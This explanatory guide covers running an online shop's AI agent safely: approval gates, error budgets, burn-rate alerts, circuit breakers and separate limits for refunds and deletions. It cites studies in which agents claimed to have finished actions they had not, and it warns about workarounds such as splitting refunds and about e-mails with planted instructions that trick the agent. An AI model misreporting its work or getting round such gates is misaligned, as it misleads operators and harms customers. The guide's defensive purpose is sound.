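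If the gate would have stopped none of the legitimate calls in a trial, the false-block rate is probably below three divided by the number of those calls. This gives a rough idea of how long to run the trial. With 300 legitimate refunds, the rate is probably below 1 per cent, and with 1,000 it is probably below 0.3 per cent. The estimate assumes that later calls resemble those in the trial, so a quiet month is a poor guide to the weeks before Christmas.

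Shadow mode lets harmful calls through, so employees should keep approving refunds as before until enforcement begins. The trial also can't show how the model will react when a call is refused. *Mind the GAP* (2026) used a similar mode to record what models attempt without influencing them. In that study, a model learns about the rules only when enforcement is on and a call fails. Once the shop starts enforcing, it should watch for workarounds such as splitting a large refund into several small ones.

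A new hourly limit can block calls as soon as it takes effect. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a company's gateway for its AI traffic, warns that a new limit counts usage from the start of the current period. If the agent has made 20 refund calls since 10:00 and the shop switches on the limit at 10:40, the next call fails. The gateway lets administrators test a draft rule against current usage before enabling it.

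### Signs of a gate that isn't working

A broken gate can look like a quiet one, so the shop should look for these signs:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The gate allows everything | It is still in shadow mode, or missing declarations cause it to skip checks | Send a harmless call that breaks a rule every day, and raise an alarm if it passes |
| Warnings pile up | Nobody is responsible for reading them | Turn each kind of warning into a block or a review, or remove it |
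| The payment account shows refunds that the gate never recorded | Calls are taking another route | Find the credentials they used and revoke them |
| A record shows a block, but the call went out | The host ignores the decision | Stop the agent until the host obeys it |
| A new limit has no effect | The gate is still using the old contract | Compare the saved version with the one in force |
| Calls continue while the gate is down | The host fails open | Switch off the gate in a test environment and check that calls stop |

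The daily test call should go to a test account, in case the gate lets it through. It should also take the same route as the agent's real calls, because a test sent directly to the gate can't reveal a host that ignores the gate's decisions.

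## Setting an error budget for tool calls

The shop's contract allows 5 failures in every 1,000 calls to `issue_refund`. This allowance is an error budget, an idea from site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for running large services. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the budget settles a recurring dispute between developers, who want to release code quickly, and the engineers who keep a service running, who want fewer changes. Both sides agree in advance how much unreliability is acceptable, and developers can keep releasing until the service has used up that amount.

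### Target, budget and burn rate

An indicator measures the share of events that went well, such as successful calls divided by all calls. A service-level objective (SLO) sets a target for it, and the error budget is the number of failures the target leaves over:

- budget = (1 − target) × number of calls
- burn rate = failure rate ÷ (1 − target)
- time until the budget is spent = period ÷ burn rate

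Suppose the shop's agent makes 200,000 tool calls in 30 days, with a target success rate of 99.5 per cent. The budget is 0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000 failures. If 2 per cent of calls fail, the burn rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4, or four times the sustainable rate. The budget then lasts 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 days.

Google's *Implementing SLOs* rejects a target of 100 per cent, partly because it would rule out any change to the service. It recommends measuring over the last four weeks instead of a calendar month, so that a serious outage on the 31st still counts on the 1st.

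An operator shouldn't wait until the budget is gone to act. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests these thresholds as a starting point, shown here with the number of failures they would mean for the shop:

| Budget spent | Within | Burn rate | Failures at the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 20 | Call an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 50 | Call an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 100 | Open a ticket for working hours |

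A steady 2 per cent failure rate is too low to set off either of the first two alerts. It would open a ticket after 18 hours, when 100 calls had failed.

### What counts as a failure

These figures depend on what the shop counts as a failure. Tool calls can fail in at least five ways, and a program can't detect all of them:

| Failure | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Transport error | The host can't reach the server | Automatically, from the host's log |
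| Schema violation | The server returns a `refund_id` of the wrong type | Automatically, when the host validates the result |
| Contract block | The gate refuses a refund of 800 euros | Automatically, from the gate's records |
| Unknown outcome | A refund times out | Automatically at first, then by checking the payment account |
| Wrong effect | A valid refund goes to the wrong customer | By sampling, and by comparing records with the payment account |

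Rodrigues and Vas recommend logging each call's tool name, input hash, response time, output size and error code. These fields are enough to count most of the automatic cases if the program also reads the result. A monitor that counts only failed web requests would miss results with `isError` set, such as a failed payment.

A call that the gate correctly blocks shouldn't count against the tool's error budget. If it did, anyone could exhaust the budget by sending e-mails with planted instructions, and employees would have a reason to loosen the contract. Blocking a legitimate refund is a failure, but the gate can't detect such mistakes, so an employee has to review a sample of blocked calls.

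Calls that succeed but do the wrong thing are the hardest to count. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested ways of detecting them on a live data service with several storage sites. Agents based on seven models had 30 seconds to copy a file to a named site or delete it from every site. A separate program read the actual state of the files every three seconds until the deadline. By that standard, 23 of 56 copies and 16 of 56 deletions failed. Simpler checks often disagreed:

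| Basis for accepting the task | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| No errors in the calls or the service's health | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| A language model reading the transcript | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the files when the agent reports | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Some agents gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call without reporting a problem but copied nothing. When the researchers slowed the transfers so that every copy missed its deadline, checks of monitoring calls and service health still accepted 47 of 56. These rates come from two tasks on one service, so they won't carry over to a shop, but an error log there could miss the same kinds of failure.

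Agents' reports are also unreliable in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on a benchmark of airline, retail and telecom tasks. In 616 of them (36 per cent), the agent claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't, such as a refund. The language models used as judges did little better than chance at spotting these cases, because they relied on confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better. Such a classifier could help an operator choose which runs to check by hand, but it needs labelled examples from the operator's own kind of work.

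The nightly comparison with the payment account can't catch every wrong refund, so an employee should also compare a random sample of refunds with the customers' e-mails. If 2 refunds out of 200 are wrong, the best estimate is 40 wrong refunds in 4,000, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 140. Google also suggests feeding a system inputs with known correct outputs, which the shop could do with made-up complaints about orders in a test account.

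### Many steps and hidden retries

Even a low failure rate per call adds up over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the task finishes without error about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). To reach 99 per cent for the task, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time.

Agents' failures often aren't independent. One misread tool description can spoil every call in a task, and an early mistake can lead the model into later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this second pattern self-conditioning. It estimated from a manual review that failures resembling this pattern made up 20 per cent of the total on the GAIA benchmark, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. It cautions that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on these tasks.

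If each step fails 1 per cent of the time on average, the share of 20-step tasks that finish without error is 82 per cent when failures are independent, and between 80 and 99 per cent however they are related. The low end applies if no task has more than one failure, and the high end if all the failures fall in the same 1 per cent of tasks. Clustered failures affect fewer tasks but cause more errors in each. A single task might send ten wrong refunds, which is a good reason to limit refunds per task as well as per month.

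Long chains of tool calls can work when their steps are checked. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a calculation with 196 tool steps as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, only 14 per cent of such runs would be free of errors. The method had the model work out each basic operation several times and compare the answers, which made the arithmetic more reliable.

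Assuming independence is more dangerous when an operator relies on two safeguards. If each misses 1 per cent of bad calls, both together miss 1 in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Google warns against making the same calculation for two copies of a service, because they usually share dependencies that can fail together. Similarly, the same sentence can cause two model-based reviewers to miss a bad call.

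Retries make a failing tool look healthy. Suppose each attempt to call `get_order` has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, and the host retries up to three times. All four attempts fail in only 1 of 10,000 cases, so a count of final outcomes misses almost all the failures. In another part of their experiment, Orzechowski and colleagues withheld an agent's completion report until the separate program had confirmed the result. All 56 copies without the added delay eventually succeeded, but 29 failed on the first attempt. The researchers kept the first verdict on record even when a copy later succeeded, and an operator should likewise count both failed attempts and failed tasks.

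### Separate budgets for reads and destructive calls

A single budget for all four of the shop's tools would protect refunds poorly. If 4,000 of the 200,000 monthly calls are refunds, the agent could get a quarter of them wrong and still stay within the budget of 1,000 failures. If it made 20 deletions and erased the wrong customer every time, it would use only 2 per cent of the budget.

Google recommends separate targets for requests of unequal importance. *Embracing Risk* compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. The number of errors may be the same, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down in the second case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves safety out of its overall score, because averaging would hide the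 risk from an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest of the time.

The shop could divide its allowance like this:

| Tool | Calls in 30 days | Allowance | When it is spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | 180,000 | 900 failed calls | Freeze upgrades |
| `add_note` | 16,000 | 80 failed calls | Stop writing notes |
| `issue_refund` | 4,000 | 20 failed calls, of which at most 3 wrong payments | Require approval for every refund |
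| `delete_customer` | 20 | No wrong deletions | Switch the tool off |

Under the last row, one wrong deletion is enough to stop the tool. This is different from requiring that no deletion ever go wrong, which would be the 100 per cent target that Google rejects. A confirmed leak of another customer's data through `get_order` should also stop that tool, even though it is read-only.

Burn-rate alerts are also less useful when calls are rare. At five or six refunds an hour, a single failure looks like a severe outage. Google suggests adding artificial traffic or combining small services, but successful test calls can hide real failures, and combining refunds with lookups would recreate the pooled budget. Google accepts that investigating every failure may make sense for one-off, high-value requests, but points out that the alert comes too late for the failed request.

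### How many clean calls are enough

A low failure rate takes many calls to demonstrate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of three used earlier to estimate the gate's false-block rate. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive calls without a failure, and showing that it is below the contract's 5 in 1,000 takes about 600.

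The shop would need a little over three weeks to collect 3,000 calls at 4,000 refunds a month, but more than 12 years at 20 deletions a month. Deletions are too rare to provide enough data to justify letting the agent delete customers unsupervised, so the shop has to rely on approval and a delay before the handler erases a record.

If one of the 3,000 calls fails, the shop needs about 4,700 calls in total to support the same claim. A call counts as clean only if someone has checked its effect, because a log without errors may still contain wrong refunds. The count should start again after an upgrade.

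### When the budget is spent

An error budget makes a difference only if the operator has agreed beforehand what happens when it runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), by a Google engineer, gives a sample policy for a game. Once the service exceeds its four-week budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the cause.

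An operator of tool calls has more options than a freeze:

- **Freeze upgrades.** Thurgood attributes roughly 70 per cent of outages to changes, so a freeze removes a major cause. It doesn't stop a supplier from changing a remote tool.
- **Return to the last pinned version.** This makes sense if the failures began with an upgrade, the old version is still available and it has no known security flaw. The operator has to cancel waiting calls first.
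- **Drop to read-only.** The host withholds every tool that changes something. The shop's agent can still look up orders, while employees handle the refunds.
- **Require approval.** Employees see every refund for a while. Because of approval fatigue, this suits only a small number of doubtful calls.
- **Open a circuit breaker.** A program counts recent failures and refuses further calls once they pass a limit.

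When the circuit breaker is open, it blocks all calls. After a pause, it lets one test call through and closes again if the call succeeds. It can react within seconds, whereas a monthly budget may take days to run out. For `issue_refund`, the test call should refund a test account rather than a customer's. Timed-out refunds must keep their original keys while the breaker is open.

In the contract, the single line for the error budget could become:

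```yaml
error_budget:
  window: 28 days
  failed_calls: 5 per 1000
  wrong_payments: 3
  when_spent: require approval for every refund
circuit_breaker:
  open_after: 3 failures in a row
  test_after: 10 minutes
  test_with: refund in the test account
```

The shop should count failures that its supplier causes, because they affect the customer with the broken lamp no matter whose server failed. Google describes two ways to handle such cases. A team can carry on as usual because it wasn't at fault, or it can halt changes anyway, which makes users happier.

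A freeze creates its own risk. Google Cloud (2018) warned that changes pile up while developers keep working, so a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends. Google Cloud also describes a gradual response to a severe outage with no obvious cause. Engineers from both teams prioritize the investigation for a week, and only then pause new features until the outage is more than 30 days old. That order is too lenient for a destructive tool, which the shop should restrict before it investigates.

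Before lifting a restriction, the shop should require an explanation of the failures and a successful series of test calls, as well as a recovered budget. The budget alone is not enough because, once a tool is turned off, old failures drop out of the four-week window and the numbers improve even if nobody has repaired anything.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Service levels for agents are still mostly proposals. *AgentSLA* (2025) offers a language for writing service-level agreements for agents, and states that no formal way to define them, nor an agreed model of agent quality, existed at the time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) goes further and makes the budget a condition for each action. An agent that operates a computer network or service may act only if

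B(t+1) ≥ B_min,

where B(t+1) is the error budget left after the action and B_min is a fixed reserve. This would stop an agent from taking chances when a service is already in trouble. But someone has to predict how many failures the action will cause, which is difficult for an action nobody has tried before.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that Google's methods carry over to agents if reliability also covers decision quality, task completion and the cost of each operation. It also criticises current practice for having no principled explanation of why the methods work and where they will fail.

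There is little evidence that error budgets reduce harm from agents. None of these works compares similar agents with and without a budget, and Google's books draw on the company's own experience with conventional services. Orzechowski and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but they mention error budgets only as a possible later use of their verdicts. Their check confirmed 109 completed copies, and later observations contradicted none of them. This result supports measuring outcomes independently, which a budget requires, but it is not evidence that the budget itself reduces harm.

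An operator can still justify a budget as a low-effort way to decide in advance when to intervene. Waiting for better models is a poor alternative. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### Budgets and attackers

Critics can object that a failure rate describes random faults, while an attacker chooses when and how a tool fails. The shop's agent might handle 3,000 refunds correctly and then receive an e-mail whose wording tricks it every time. An attacker could also obtain three fraudulent refunds of 100 euros each month, which need no approval and stay within the limit on wrong payments. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their reliability measures, and Orzechowski and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion from their study, so neither offers evidence against this objection.

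The objection is right that an error budget can't guarantee protection against attackers. That protection has to come from the gate, narrow credentials and hard limits on each call, which apply however often an attacker tries. A budget can still expose an attack that causes many failures, and comparing refunds with the payment account may reveal one that causes fewer. Once an employee confirms that an attack succeeded, the shop should treat it as a security incident and restrict the tool immediately, regardless of how much of the budget is left.
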